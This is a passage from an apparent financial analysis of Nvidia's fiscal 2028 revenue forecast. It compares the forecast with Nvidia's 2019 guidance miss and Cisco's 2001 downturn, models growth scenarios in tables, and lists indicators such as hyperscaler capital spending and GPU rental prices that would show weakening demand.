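Both times, Nvidia gave its forecast with only about ten weeks of the quarter left. Until shortly before each miss, it also believed it was struggling to keep up with demand. Cryptocurrency miners' purchases had looked much like gamers' purchases, just as duplicate orders now might look like real demand for AI chips.

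The August 2026 forecast was Nvidia's first for a year that had not begun. The closest precedent is from February 2019, when Nvidia said, a few weeks into fiscal 2020, that revenue for the year would be flat or slightly down. Three months later, it went back to forecasting one quarter at a time because data center customers had paused their spending and it could not see far ahead. Revenue for fiscal 2020 fell 7%.

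### Why a year is much harder to forecast than a quarter

When Nvidia gives quarterly guidance, the quarter is usually about a month old. Most of the equipment it will sell is already in production, and the company knows which customers are waiting. The August forecast covered a period ending 17 months later, so it also depended on chips that TSMC hadn't started making and data centers that were still unfinished.

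Small errors also add up over a year. Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion covers a 14-week quarter, so at the same weekly pace a normal 13-week quarter would bring in about $121 billion. The table starts from that figure and shows how different quarterly growth rates would affect fiscal 2028.

| Growth per quarter | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Growth over fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $483 billion | 14% |
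| 5% | $546 billion | 29% |
| 10% | $616 billion | 45% |
| 15% | $693 billion | 64% |
| 18% | $743 billion | 75% |

If quarterly growth were 13% instead of 18%, revenue would grow by only 56% for the year. Nvidia's quarterly forecasts are usually off by about five percentage points, though recently they have been too low.

A pause in growth could also make the forecast fail, even if no customer cancelled anything. If weekly revenue stayed flat for one quarter and then resumed growth of 18% a quarter, fiscal 2028 revenue would be about $629 billion, 48% more than in fiscal 2027. Barclays analysts, quoted by Associated Press, expect the risks facing AI to make construction "slower and more selective rather than derail it". They meant this as reassurance, but slower construction would be enough for Nvidia to miss its forecast.

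Growth will also have to speed up next year to meet the forecast. The guidance for the current quarter implies that weekly revenue will rise by only about 4% from the third quarter, or about 9% if Nvidia beats the guidance by its usual 5%. Even from 9%, growth would have to roughly double to reach 18% a quarter. The price increases planned for early fiscal 2028 should help, since an average rise of 15% would supply most of one quarter's growth. Rubin should also help as suppliers make more of it.

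Nvidia's annual growth has changed suddenly before. Revenue grew 61% in fiscal 2022, hardly at all in fiscal 2023, and 126% in fiscal 2024. Nothing in its 2021 quarterly guidance gave reason to expect either the slowdown or the boom.

### Cisco in 2000

The network equipment maker Cisco made the best-known growth forecast to fail during a shortage. It was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its revenue grew 55% to $18.9 billion in the fiscal year ending that July, and in late 2000 it expected growth of 50% to 60% for the following year. Its chief executive, John Chambers, said in December that he had never been more optimistic about the company.

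Cisco couldn't get enough parts, and customers were waiting months for some products. It promised suppliers more business and built up its inventory, which roughly doubled to $2.5 billion between July 2000 and January 2001. Some customers were also placing duplicate orders. Then internet start-ups and young telecoms companies ran out of money, and larger companies cut their budgets. Cisco's revenue fell 30%, from $6.7 billion in the quarter ending in January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next. It wrote off $2.25 billion of excess inventory. Revenue for the full year still grew by 18% because the first half was strong.

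That was about 24% less revenue than the middle of Cisco's forecast implied. If Nvidia fell short of $741 billion by the same proportion, its revenue would be about $563 billion, 33% more than in fiscal 2027 and almost what analysts expected for fiscal 2028 before the August call. Cisco missed by that much even though only about eight months of its fiscal year remained when it made its forecast. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 hasn't started yet.

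Nvidia's contracts with suppliers leave it more exposed to a drop in sales than Cisco was. Cisco's write-off equaled about a tenth of its revenue that year, and a tenth of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue would be about $42 billion. But Nvidia's supply commitments of $390 billion are almost as large as its annual revenue, so if its sales dropped as abruptly as Cisco's did, its write-off could be a much larger share of revenue.

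Nvidia's customers are stronger than Cisco's were, however. The hyperscalers have other businesses profitable enough to let them keep building through a bad year if they choose to, while many of Cisco's fastest-growing customers depended entirely on investors. The frontier labs and neoclouds are more like those Cisco customers.

It is less clear whether Nvidia can see future demand better than Cisco could. Cisco was famous for information systems that let managers follow orders day by day, but some of those orders were duplicates and others came from companies that would soon be bankrupt. Nvidia checks its customers' sites and financing, which is better evidence than orders because canceling an order costs a customer far less than abandoning a half-built data center. But those checks can become outdated if lenders lend less, and the Associated Press reports that high interest rates are already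 making it harder to borrow for AI construction.

A fall as sudden as Cisco's looks unlikely in fiscal 2028, mainly because the hyperscalers are profitable and many sites are already under construction. Growth of 50% or 60% seems much more plausible. That would miss Nvidia's forecast, though it would be an excellent year for any other company.

### What would lower the forecast, and where it would show first

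As long as Nvidia has more buyers than chips, weaker demand would appear in its customers' financial statements and the chip rental market before it appeared in Nvidia's own revenue.

| What could go wrong | Figure to watch | Recent level |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers cut their building plans | Their capital spending forecasts for 2027, due with results in late January and April | Kress expects $1.3 trillion for the top five |
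| Frontier labs grow more slowly or can't raise money | Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $81 billion annualized at the end of October |
| Cloud companies have more GPUs than users need | Hourly rental prices for Hopper and Blackwell | B300 rents more than 60% above their launch level |
| Chips or memory arrive late | TSMC's monthly revenue and memory makers' quarterly results | Nvidia says supply supports growth of 75% |
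| Data centers open late | Neoclouds' forecasts, and Nvidia's inventory | $32 billion of inventory in July |
| Customers become reluctant or short of cash | Average time they take to pay Nvidia | 60 days in July |
| The US tightens export controls again | Commerce Department rules and Nvidia's filings with the securities regulator | No data center computing revenue from China in the forecast |

Hyperscalers' capital spending is probably the most useful of these figures, because they buy more than half of Nvidia's data center equipment and announce their plans months before they take delivery. Combined plans for 2027 closer to $1.0 trillion would be a clear sign that the forecast is at risk.

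Anthropic's finances have become easier to follow since its shares began trading in November, because listed companies must publish quarterly accounts. Its revenue is a good test of whether people will keep paying for AI. OpenAI's finances matter at least as much to Nvidia, but investors mostly learn about them from press reports.

Rents for older Hopper GPUs should fall as Rubin spreads, so falling GPU rents would not necessarily mean that cloud companies had bought too many chips. A fall in rents for new chips as well would suggest that they had, and smaller neoclouds with loans to repay would be hurt first.

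Construction delays tend to show up in neoclouds' forecasts. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late with a data center, even though demand was strong. Nvidia's inventory is a less precise sign of these delays, because it also rises when a part is missing or a product launch is near.

Credit could tighten before any of these figures changed. In November, Moody's kept Nvidia's rating at Aa1, its second-highest grade, but lowered the outlook from positive to stable, EconoTimes reports. That has little direct effect on sales. A sharp rise in borrowing costs for neoclouds would be more serious, because they need new loans to pay for the chips they plan to buy.

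Several of these figures, including details of Nvidia's unpaid bills and guarantees, appear only in its full quarterly report. Nvidia usually files that report on the same day as its results, but it delayed the one for the third quarter. Kress said on 1 December that the report was nearly complete.

Nvidia's next results, due in late February or early March 2027, will include its first quarterly guidance for fiscal 2028. To reach $741 billion for the year by growing at the same rate each quarter, Nvidia would need revenue of about $142 billion in the first quarter, which ends in early May. Its revenue usually beats its guidance by about 5%, so guidance of around $135 billion would be consistent with that path. If Nvidia forecast $125 billion and beat it by the usual margin, revenue would have to grow about 24% quarter over quarter for the rest of the year to reach $741 billion.
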